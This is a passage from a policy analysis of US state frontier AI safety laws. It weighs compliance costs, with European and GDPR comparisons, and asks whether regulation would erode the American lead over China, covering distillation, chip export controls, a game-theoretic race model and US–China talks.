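Lawyers disagree about how well the three laws fit together. Levi and colleagues see another piece of an "emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the laws substantially harmonized and in effect a national standard. The statutes support the second view, at least for now, since one plan and a 72-hour reporting routine would satisfy all three. The laws also let state agencies accept reports made under an equally strict federal rule, although New York would require a copy and Illinois would accept only a federal rule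 that came with equivalent audits. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as a minimum standard instead of a limit on state rules, one incident report could therefore meet both state and federal requirements.

New York is the most likely source of new differences. Its oversight office can write further rules on reporting and publication, so developers' duties there may grow.

### Estimates of what compliance costs

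California's legislative analysts estimated SB 53's cost to the state but not to companies. The state Justice Department expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses. That estimate seems to date from an earlier draft, in which the department would have received the incident reports that now go to the Office of Emergency Services. It's still useful for estimating what companies might pay in New York and Illinois, where large developers cover the state's costs. If an oversight office cost $2 million a year and six companies split the bill equally, each would pay about $333,000.

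The closest thing to an official estimate for developers comes from a rule the Commerce Department proposed under Biden's 2023 executive order. The rule would have required companies with very large models or computing clusters to report to the department every quarter. The department estimated that this would take a total of 5,000 hours a year across zero to 15 companies. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divides this by 15 to get 333 hours per company. If only five companies had to report, the average would be 1,000 hours.

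CCIA, TechNet and the US Chamber of Commerce told the department that 5,000 hours was far too low. The head of a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency estimated the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company, but her firm doesn't train frontier models. Official estimates of paperwork are often inaccurate. The Government Accountability Office reviewed 200 of them in 2018 and found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

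Rinehart, who works at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, tried to produce better estimates by having ChatGPT, Claude and Grok act as compliance officers and estimate the hours that the federal rule would take in its first year. Their estimates were 280, 1,140 and 380 hours. He takes his results as a sign that official figures are too optimistic. Most of his tests on California's privacy rules fit that reading, but on the federal rule, one chatbot's estimate was below the official figure and another's was only slightly above it.

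In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) uses the same method to estimate that complying with New York's bill would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. At $100.61 an hour, the wage for lawyers in a California estimate that he cites, the first year would cost between about $108,000 and $283,000. At $395 an hour, a market rate for contract software engineers, the high end of the first-year range would be $1.1 million.

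These numbers are closer to informed guesses than to measurements, because chatbots produced them without company accounts to consult. They also apply to a June 2025 draft that included audits, five years of record-keeping and a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, none of which survived in that form. If the estimates were roughly right for the draft, the final act should cost less. Even if the true cost were ten times the estimates, the first year would cost at most about $11 million, a small sum for most companies that train frontier models.

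Total compliance cost also overstates the cost a law adds. Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, wrote with its allies that the duties were minimal compared with what large developers already did voluntarily. The group had an interest in making the bill look cheap, but the legislature's findings also describe published safety plans as existing industry practice. For a company that already has a plan and a risk team, the added cost is mostly legal review, incident procedures and, in Illinois, the audit.

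### Two European figures

Larger cost estimates in the American debate often come from Europe. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* that the European Commission estimates the EU's AI Act adds €23,850 to €40,400 in compliance costs for each high-risk system of a certain kind. Mills gives no title, date or method for the estimate, so it's hard to judge.

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the act put compliance costs lower, at about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. A study for the Commission the same year, led by Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, estimated that five requirements would together cost €29,277 per system. That total is within Mills's range, so the range may come from the study, but this is a guess.

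The figure has little bearing on frontier safety. High-risk systems under the European act are products such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. Mills adds that the range applies to systems already under product-safety rules, and that other systems would cost more because their makers have fewer existing controls to build on. A bank with 50 systems in the first group would pay about €2 million at the top of the range. OpenAI might train only a few frontier models in the same period, and the state laws don't impose a cost for each application.

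The second figure is far bigger. An article on Mondaq estimates that two EU laws cost American technology firms up to $50 billion a year. The laws are the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the conduct of dominant platforms, and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online content and advertising. The estimate assumes that the firms spend 2% of their global revenue on compliance, which implies total revenue of $2.5 trillion. The article gives no evidence for the 2% alongside the figure, such as a survey or company accounts.

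The estimate is proportional to the assumed share of revenue, so a 0.2% share would give $5 billion and a 4% share would give $100 billion. Using global revenue is also questionable for laws that apply in Europe, although a company that redesigns its products worldwide may have costs outside the EU. The same method would give absurd results for SB 53. Estimated compliance costs would be about $10 million for a developer with $510 million in revenue and about $1 billion for one with $50 billion, although both would write much the same plan.

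### Lessons from the EU's privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) offers better evidence of how a technology law can affect businesses. It has governed the handling of personal data in the EU since May 2018, and economists have measured its effects by comparing markets before and after that date.

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, 2018) compared investment in young technology companies in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect. If investment in both had been moving in parallel before the law, a gap that opened afterwards would probably be due to it. The paper found that, relative to the United States, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% and the amount raised in an average deal fell by 39.6%. The data ended only a few months after the law took effect, when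 investors were still unsure how regulators would apply it, so the figures may include a temporary shock. Some investors may also have moved money from Europe to the United States, which would widen the gap without reducing overall investment by as much.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel (2022) studied 4.1 million apps on Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store, and the number of new ones fell by half in the quarters after the GDPR took effect. The fall in new apps is more worrying than the departures, because many of the apps that left had few users, while nobody knows in advance which new apps will succeed. The economists used a model of the market to estimate that the law would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third, not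 counting the value of better privacy. Because apps sell worldwide, the study had no comparable group of apps unaffected by the law, and other changes at Google could account for part of the drop.

These studies are good evidence that compliance costs can matter, but their percentages don't carry over to frontier safety laws. GDPR applies to two-person start-ups as well as to Google, and it restricts the use of personal data, which many free apps relied on for income. Its fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. SB 53 applies to only a handful of developers and doesn't restrict how they make money. A state law on AI in hiring or lending would be more comparable to GDPR, because it can apply to thousands of small firms.

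A start-up that builds on another company's model could still pay indirectly if the developer raised its prices. The amount depends on the developer's compliance costs relative to its revenue.

### A worked comparison of two developers

Marlow and Orrin are imaginary companies that train frontier models. Marlow has just passed the $500 million threshold, and Orrin is a hundred times larger. Of the figures below, only Marlow's training cost has an outside source. *SB 53 FAQs*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, reported in 2025 that a training run at the legal threshold would cost in the high tens of millions of dollars. This example assumes $80 million.

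| Item, per year | Marlow | Orrin | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $510 million | $50 billion | Assumption |
| Training frontier models | $80 million | $10 billion | One run at the threshold for Marlow; assumption for Orrin |
| Compliance staff at $300,000 each | $1.8 million (6 people) | $6 million (20 people) | Assumption |
| Independent audit | $1.5 million | $5 million | Assumption |
| Outside lawyers | $0.5 million | $2 million | Assumption |
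| Fees to New York and Illinois | $0.7 million | $0.7 million | Assumes $2 million per state, split equally among six developers |
| Total compliance cost | $4.5 million | $13.7 million | Sum of the four items above |
| Share of revenue | 0.9% | 0.03% | Calculation |
| Share of training cost | 5.6% | 0.14% | Calculation |

The staffing assumption is deliberately high. Six full-time employees work about 12,500 hours a year, more than four times the highest estimate Rinehart got from a chatbot. The example also treats all the work as new, although both companies would probably do some of it without a law. If Marlow would have spent half the money anyway, the three laws would add about $2.3 million a year.

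Orrin would hardly notice the cost. If it passed all of it on to customers, its prices would rise by 0.03%, so a start-up that spent $1 million a year on Orrin's models would pay about $300 more. Marlow's cost is more noticeable, but a company of its size can easily pay it. If every compliance cost were five times as high, Marlow would face a serious burden of $22.5 million, or 4.4% of its revenue and 28% of its training budget, while Orrin would spend 0.14% of its revenue.

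The $1 million maximum penalty is just as uneven a burden. Marlow earns that much in about 17 hours and Orrin in about ten minutes. For Orrin, a public lawsuit or an angry customer is probably a stronger reason to comply than the fine.

### Whether compliance slows a developer

Compliance work on this scale could slow a company if it occupied people who are hard to replace. Suppose two of Marlow's six compliance staff would otherwise have worked on its 150-person research team. The team would lose 1.3% of its people and, if progress were proportional to staff, would fall about five days behind over a year. Hiring more researchers would reduce the loss, but experienced ones are scarce.

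The filings should cause little delay, because none of the three laws requires a developer to wait for the state's approval or an auditor's report before releasing a model. A long delay is most likely to come from a company's own safety plan. The plan may require a developer that finds a dangerous capability to finish its safeguards before releasing the model, and delay does the most good in that situation.

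Delaying a release can cost a developer much more than paperwork. If a new model would raise Orrin's revenue by 20%, releasing it six weeks late would cost about $1.2 billion in sales, more than 80 times Orrin's yearly compliance cost. The same delay would cost Marlow about $12 million. The possibility of delay is therefore a better reason for companies to object to safety rules than the cost of compliance staff.

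Anthropic recently delayed training and releasing new models, though no law required it to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

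The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model to estimate in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. This may be partly because Anthropic's researchers can keep running smaller experiments during the pause and use what they learn once the large run starts.

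This estimate weakens the claim that every week of delay sets progress back a week. But it comes from a model, and Anthropic could choose a convenient time to pause, which a company under a legal order might not be able to do. A pause that also stopped the smaller experiments would presumably set progress back further. The estimate also complicates the case for pauses, because if a six-week pause delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, most of the benefit has to come from the security and alignment work that Anthropic does in the meantime.

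### Fixed costs and the advantage of incumbents

In the worked example, compliance takes about 32 times as large a share of Marlow's revenue as of Orrin's, because many of the costs are fixed. A safety plan, for example, takes roughly as much work to write whether a company has one million customers or a hundred million. Critics such as David Sacks conclude that safety rules protect the companies that already lead.

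Research on GDPR gives this concern some support. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that in the week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer outside suppliers of advertising, analytics and similar services for EU visitors. Websites tended to keep the biggest suppliers, especially Google and Facebook, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Most of the overall increase had disappeared by the end of 2018, but the increase in advertising, which regulators watched most closely, had not. In *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), Chinchih Chen, Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente found that profits fell by about 8% at companies exposed to the law, while the largest technology companies suffered no significant loss.

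State legislators tried to avoid this problem by setting thresholds that exempt most potential competitors of OpenAI and Google from the main duties until they are substantial businesses. Before that point, computing costs are a much higher barrier than the law. A newcomer that can spend $80 million on a single training run can probably also afford to write a short report on the model.

The politics of SB 53 also count against the idea that the largest companies wrote the law to hold back competitors. CCIA, whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. Legislators later raised the revenue threshold, which spared companies with revenue of $100 million to $500 million, the kind of competitor an incumbent would want to burden. Anthropic did support the bill, but the lower penalties and the loss of the audit requirement helped incumbents too, so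 industry pressure mainly made the law lighter for everyone.

Thresholds leave several problems unsolved, the first of which is a sudden jump in duties. In the example, Marlow would take on nearly all of its $4.5 million in compliance costs as its revenue rose from $499 million to $510 million. A fast-growing company would pass through that range in weeks and probably wouldn't hold back sales to avoid the duties. A slower-growing company might put off training its first frontier model, since it has no duties until training begins.

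Audits may give large developers a further advantage. Few people can audit a frontier developer's safety work, and Illinois bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other. The state delayed the audit requirement until 2028, which leaves about a year and a half to build expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. If auditors are still scarce by then, Orrin can outbid Marlow for the good ones. A public list of qualified auditors and their prices would help, as would state funding to train more.

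Small companies can also take on duties through contracts. Mills describes how business customers in Europe now ask software suppliers for compliance warranties and evidence of how they govern their AI. American customers could make similar demands of a supplier that no frontier law covers, and a statute's revenue threshold would not prevent this.

The thresholds will also become outdated as computing gets cheaper. If the price of a 10^26-operation run halved every two years, a run that cost $80 million in 2025 would cost $20 million in 2029. More companies would then qualify as frontier developers, including some far behind the leaders. The $500 million revenue threshold would still exempt many of them from the main duties, but inflation would gradually lower it in real terms. California's yearly review of its definitions could correct for both trends if legislators followed its recommendations,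 while New York and Illinois only ask their agencies to suggest updates in annual reports.

Raising the thresholds too far would create the gap that Newsom warned about in 2024, because a dangerous model can come from a small company. A longer phase-in would ease the jump without exempting any models. Illinois already gives a newly large developer 90 days to hire an auditor. If it allowed a year, Marlow could spread the work over a normal budget cycle, and Orrin would gain nothing from the change.

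## Whether regulation would cost the United States its lead over China

A safety rule shortens the American lead only if it slows American developers more than Chinese ones. Paperwork hardly slows a large developer, so the rules that matter are those that delay a model's training or release. A delay's effect on the lead depends on how far ahead American developers are and how much their Chinese competitors rely on new American models.

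### How far behind the best Chinese models are

Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the gap has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14.

Epoch and CAISI, the federal testing centre, measure the gap in much the same way. They run many models on many tests and estimate each model's ability from the difficulty of the tasks it solves. The gap is the time between the release of the newest Chinese model and the release of the first American model that was as capable. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), for example, found that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, so the gap was about six months.

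Other estimates vary with the model and the tests:

- In April, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind on a broad set of tests.
- In July, Britain's AI Security Institute found leading open models four to seven months behind in hacking skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, according to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*.
- Moonshot's Kimi K3, also from July, was probably about six months behind in hacking skills, according to a discussion at CFR, a foreign policy think tank.
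- In December, the engineer Sebastian Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched an Anthropic model released only 64 days before it, as HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026) reported.

Estimates in percentages make the gap look much smaller. Business Today (2026) quoted Stanford University's AI Index, which put the American lead at 2.7% in March and called the gap "effectively closed". ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) took its 6% figure, for June, from Bloomberg Intelligence. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3% in October.

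A small difference in test scores can hide many months of progress, because strong and weak models both score close to 100% on easy tests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a school mathematics contest and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 99.5%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%. The US lead is therefore better measured in months, though those estimates are disputed. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted that CAISI found a widening gap where an independent index showed a steady one, and suggested that the agency might have a political agenda. But Epoch's average gap of seven months, which doesn't depend on CAISI, is close to CAISI's results.

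The gap also depends on when it is measured, since it is smallest just after a Chinese company releases a model and grows with the next American release. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July but ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Comparisons based on release dates also leave out models that American companies have but haven't released. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview six weeks before its announcement, as scaling01 pointed out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

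The blogger also distinguished two measures of China's lag. The usual one is how long ago American models were as good as today's Chinese ones, which put Kimi K3 about five months behind. The other is how long China will need to match today's American models, and the trend suggested 11 months for Mythos Preview. The second figure matters more for security because it estimates how long defenders have to prepare, but it is less certain because it is a forecast.

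Sacks's estimate of six to nine months is therefore reasonable, though towards the high end. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on copying could widen the gap to nine months.

### Chips, electricity, talent and copying

China is behind mainly because it lacks advanced chips. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the leading Chinese ones (in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*). On past trends, that advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. Export controls also make computing power more expensive for Chinese companies, by about 60% according to a tentative estimate from the AI Futures Project.

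China has far more electricity than the United States, and in 2025 it added ten times as much generating capacity, more than 540 gigawatts, according to SAN's *The US is winning the AI race*. But more electricity can't make up for a shortage of chips, and industry uses almost two-thirds of China's supply, according to Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Cheap power does help China run less efficient chips, so it will matter more if Chinese factories start making enough of them.

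The evidence on talent is mixed. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, according to Qian. But SAN reports that the number of AI researchers and engineers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. That decline could shrink the American lead over the next decade, whatever Congress decides about safety.

Chinese developers make up for part of their chip shortage by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A developer that distills somebody else's model without permission also avoids the cost of developing the stronger model.

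Distillation has grown quickly. In testimony to the Senate, Toner (2026) described Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. By September, Anthropic had counted more than 180 million messages from five companies in five months. The Institute for Progress estimates that China would be 13 months behind without distillation, and that distillation shortens the lag by about 6.5 months. The estimate fits the measured gap well, but it is based on little evidence, and the companies that report the copying have a commercial interest in stopping it.

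### Would a slower America mean a slower China?

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment compares American AI to a speedboat and Chinese AI to a water-skier it tows, who slows down when the boat does. The Conversation uses this comparison to argue that American regulation would also delay China.

The table below shows how a single delay would affect a seven-month lead. The middle column assumes that Chinese developers lose no time, and the right-hand column assumes that they lose half as much time as American developers.

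| American delay | Lead if China loses no time | Lead if China loses half as much |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 6.5 months | 6.8 months |
| 6 weeks | 5.6 months | 6.3 months |
| 3 months | 4 months | 5.5 months |
| 6 months | 1 month | 4 months |

A two-week delay is smaller than the difference between any two good estimates of the US lead. A six-month delay could erase nearly all of it if Chinese developers were not delayed. The table also overstates the loss from any delay that lets research continue, such as Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run.

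How much an American delay would also slow China depends on what American companies have to stop doing. If a rule delayed only public release, American researchers would keep improving their models in private while Chinese developers waited for new ones to copy. ChinaTalk argues that such a rule would probably preserve the true lead and might widen it. Chinese companies could still top the public rankings during the wait and win some customers, so an American company might lose sales without the country losing its technical lead.

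A limit on training would reduce the American lead more. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power gives a lead of 13 months, each doubling adds a little over three months. By that rough calculation, American laboratories would lose about three months of their lead if they gave up half of their computing power, and more than six if they gave up three-quarters. ChinaTalk expects such restrictions to shorten the lead but not eliminate it.

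The water-skier comparison fails if US developers stop for long, because Chinese developers have their own researchers, data and chips and would continue to advance, only more slowly. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has given up distillation. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told employees in July that copying could narrow the gap but would make it hard to overtake the leaders, and he accepted that ByteDance would fall behind for a while.

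American companies are also trying to stop Chinese developers from distilling their models, which means training on the models' outputs. Anthropic says that new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, therefore recommend estimating what the gap would be during an American slowdown instead of relying on today's gap. If the defences stopped distillation completely, Chinese developers would no longer slow down when American ones did, but the American lead might grow towards 13 months. A three-month delay would then leave a lead of about ten months, more than the United States has now. Stopping distillation is therefore compatible with slowing down for safety, provided that the defences succeed before the slowdown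 begins.

### When a shorter lead harms security

The argument's fourth step, that a smaller lead makes the country less secure, has had much less scrutiny than the size of the lead. Officials and company leaders seldom say how much harm they expect from losing a month. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be, and nobody had a clear answer. Amodei has suggested an upper limit on slowing down, warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. That limit is no help in judging whether a six-month lead is noticeably more dangerous than a seven-month lead.

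The clearest benefit of a lead is time to prepare. If an American model can find serious software flaws, network operators can use it to repair their systems before a Chinese model with the same skill appears. The Chinese model would be more dangerous if it were open, since anyone could download it and remove its safeguards. But a law that delays the American model's public release takes preparation time from operators only if they also have to wait for the model. If the law gave trusted defenders early access, they could have more time than under an immediate release, because Chinese developers would have no new public model to copy.

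Military advantage depends on more than which country has the best model. A country with more chips can run more copies of a slightly weaker model, and armed forces that adopt new software quickly may gain more than those that have better software but take years to install it. Kyle Chan testified to Congress that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and other sectors, not to build an AI with general human abilities. The gap between frontier models is a poor measure of success in spreading AI through an economy.

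A short lead would matter far more if AI systems began to improve their successors with little human help. Suppose AI doubled a company's research speed once it reached a certain level, and the company reached that level seven months before its rival. By the time the rival got there, the company would have done work that would have taken 14 months at the old speed. A delay just before that point could therefore set the company back by more than the length of the delay. The same acceleration would leave less time to notice a dangerous flaw, so it strengthens the case for both safety work and speed.

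### China's rules for its own companies

China restricts what its AI developers can release. In 2021 the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and other agencies adopted rules that require companies to register recommendation algorithms that can influence public opinion. Later rules covered synthetic images and voices, and since September 2025 companies have had to label AI-generated content.

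China's rules for chatbots, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, took effect in August 2023. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and register the service if it could influence public opinion. The chatbot must uphold "core socialist values", and a 2024 technical standard sets out how to test this. The company prepares at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set of legitimate ones.

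Registration in practice means government approval, so for public chatbots China already has something like the licensing system Sacks fears in the United States. Chinese developers have nevertheless stayed within months of the American frontier. One reason may be that the measures exempt research and models not offered to the Chinese public, so the rules can delay a product's release without delaying the model's training.

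China's rules also focus more on political content than on catastrophic risk. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models it tested. The model also refused none of ten tasks to write code that exploits software flaws. An American developer under SB 53 and a Chinese developer under the 2023 measures thus both face regulation, but of quite different kinds.

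China's treatment of its largest technology companies was harsher than anything under discussion in Washington. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to start. In April 2021 they fined its affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for abusing its market power. That summer they removed the ride-hailing company Didi from app stores days after it listed in New York, banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects, and limited children to three hours of online games in a normal week. Investors in Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion.

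The crackdown disproves the claim that Beijing would never burden its own champions during a technological contest, but it is weaker evidence that such burdens do no harm. DeepSeek and Moonshot both started in 2023, after the worst of it, but nobody knows what Alibaba and Tencent would have built with the money and confidence they lost. Officials later eased the campaign and courted private companies again, which suggests they thought it had done too much damage. Since their main aim was control, the campaign doesn't show that they would accept as much damage to prevent an AI accident.

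### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used game theory to work out when competitors would neglect safety. In their model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus *s* wins, so safety slows a team down. The winner's *s* is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

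A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a safe victory is worth 1 to the winner. If a rival wins safely, a losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and one leads by 0.3. The leader can afford a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1:

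- With enmity of 1, the leader chooses 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster.
- With enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.6, and the chance falls to 40%.
- With enmity of 0.3 or less, it chooses full safety.

The leader can't choose a higher level of safety without risking its lead. If a leader with enmity of 1 chose 0.8, its rival could win by choosing slightly less than 0.5. The rival would prefer a nearly even chance of a safe victory to certain defeat, so the leader has to give up some safety to stay ahead.

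Knowing more about the race can make it more dangerous. Suppose each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, and enmity is 1. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, the chance averages 67%, because teams with similar capabilities take the greatest risks. Public rankings of AI models provide this kind of information.

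The model supports both sides of the American debate. A larger lead allows more safety, as Amodei argues, but a rule that binds only the leader can backfire if it demands too much. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, a law that held the leader to a safety level of 0.8 would tempt the rival to overtake it by choosing a level just under 0.5. The chance of disaster would rise from 40% to about 50%. A law that required 0.6 or less would not set the leader back, because it would choose 0.6 anyway.

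The model leaves out much that matters between the United States and China. It assumes the trailing team can't copy the leader, so slowing the leader never slows its rival. It also assumes a single race with one winner, while real companies release one AI system after another and several can profit. In the model, safety always reduces speed, although some real measures, such as protecting model weights from theft, help preserve a lead. The model also omits misuse by outsiders and governments that could tax, inspect or subsidise the teams. The formula helps show how lead and hostility interact, but nobody can measure the hostility between Washington and Beijing precisely enough to supply a real value.

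### Nvidia's sales as a test case

Anyone who thinks every month of the American lead counts has good reason to worry about chip exports. On the rough calculation above, doubling China's computing power would shorten that lead by about three months, as much as a three-month halt that China didn't share. Yet opponents of safety rules haven't always opposed these sales. Sacks pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales while he was at the White House, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, which argues for tighter controls.

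In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, Trump agreed to let the company sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The U.S. government was to receive 25% of the proceeds. The H200 is older than Nvidia's newest chip but far more powerful than the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits on sales to China.

Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the licensing records on 19 November 2026. Lau and colleagues report that 150,000 of the nearly 880,000 approved chips were for Tencent and 75,000 were for Alibaba. The Pentagon now classes both buyers as Chinese military companies. By May Nvidia and AMD had not delivered any of the approved chips to China, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments there. This is partly because Beijing told Chinese AI companies to hold off buying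 to protect its own chip industry. The decision to approve the chips seems to have done little to the American lead so far, though not because Washington blocked the shipments.

Huang argues that selling chips keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology, while a ban gives Chinese chip makers a protected market. Some evidence supports this. According to Harvard Kennedy School, Chinese suppliers' share of China's AI chip market rose from less than 10% before the 2022 export controls to nearly 50% three years later. DeepSeek now adapts its models to Huawei's chips. If Huawei later sells complete AI systems to other countries, the United States could lose sales and influence there.

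But market share is misleading here, because when controls keep American chips out, the Chinese share rises even if Chinese factories produce no more. 80,000 Hours puts American production of AI computing power at about 50 times China's, and reports that Huawei could find Chinese-made memory for only about 16% of its AI chips this year. Beijing's instruction not to buy the H200 also suggests China will pursue independence from American chips whether or not Nvidia sells them. American cloud companies are short of chips, so Nvidia could probably sell many of the chips meant for China at home. Nvidia's argument is better as a warning about the next ten years than as a reason to think sales today would improve security.

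Chinese companies have been able to avoid the American export ban on Nvidia's best chips by renting the chips in data centres abroad, which the rules did not prohibit. Renting became their largest source of American computing power. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and carry it home. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close this loophole.

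The new rule will be a better test of how much computing power matters than the H200 decision was. If it works, Chinese developers will lose chips they were already using. But the rule is hard to enforce, since a customer in Singapore or Malaysia may be acting for someone else. CFR reports that the White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. Congress is considering a stricter law, the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them.

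Export controls cost Nvidia sales in one of the world's largest markets. That loss is probably much greater than the few million dollars a year a frontier developer might spend to comply with state safety laws, yet many politicians who describe AI as a race accept it for the sake of security. To be consistent, they must object to a safety rule by showing that it shortens the US lead, not merely that it costs a leading American company money.

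### The 2026 talks and mutual limits

Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, discussed AI twice in autumn 2026. After Xi visited Washington in September, the United States announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Trump said the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen in November that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but he gave no details. According to the Chinese account, AI should remain "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

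None of this limits what either country's companies may train or release, but it does make it harder to argue that China would refuse any restraint. The Conversation notes that Xi called for strong AI regulation at a conference in Shanghai in 2026, and that China's ambassador to the United Nations proposed a global framework in September. China also has a selfish reason to call for regulation, since it is behind and would gain if the United States agreed to wait.

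Mutual limits would weaken the race argument considerably if both sides kept to them. If the United States and China each held every new model for three months of testing, the seven-month gap would stay about the same. In the race model, a minimum safety level of 0.8 for both teams would let a leader that is 0.3 ahead choose full safety, because its rival could overtake it only by dropping below 0.7. Applying the same minimum only to the leader made disaster more likely.

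The difficulty is finding out whether the other side has complied. If China secretly ignored the three-month wait and lost no time, the American lead would fall to four months. Limits on release would be the easiest to check, because Chinese companies publish many of their best models and CAISI can download and test them within days. To check limits on training, inspectors would need to know where large numbers of chips are and what they are being used for. That would be hard in any country, and especially in China, where companies have spent years hiding their chips from American export officials.

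## Whether voluntary government review is enough

A safety rule that narrows the United States' lead over China can still make the country safer if it prevents enough harm. The harm that oversight prevents is the hardest part of this argument to measure. In 2026 federal oversight of frontier models was mostly voluntary, and no federal law required developers to fix problems that government testers found. A series of accidents that year with AI agents, systems that carry out long computer tasks with little supervision, gives some idea of what voluntary review can catch.

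### Why Mythos prompted a federal order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software before hackers had a similar tool. OpenAI soon previewed a comparable model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, to a group it chose. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* recounts that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called financial executives to an urgent meeting. Two private companies were deciding who could start strengthening their defences early, and the government had no settled role in that decision.

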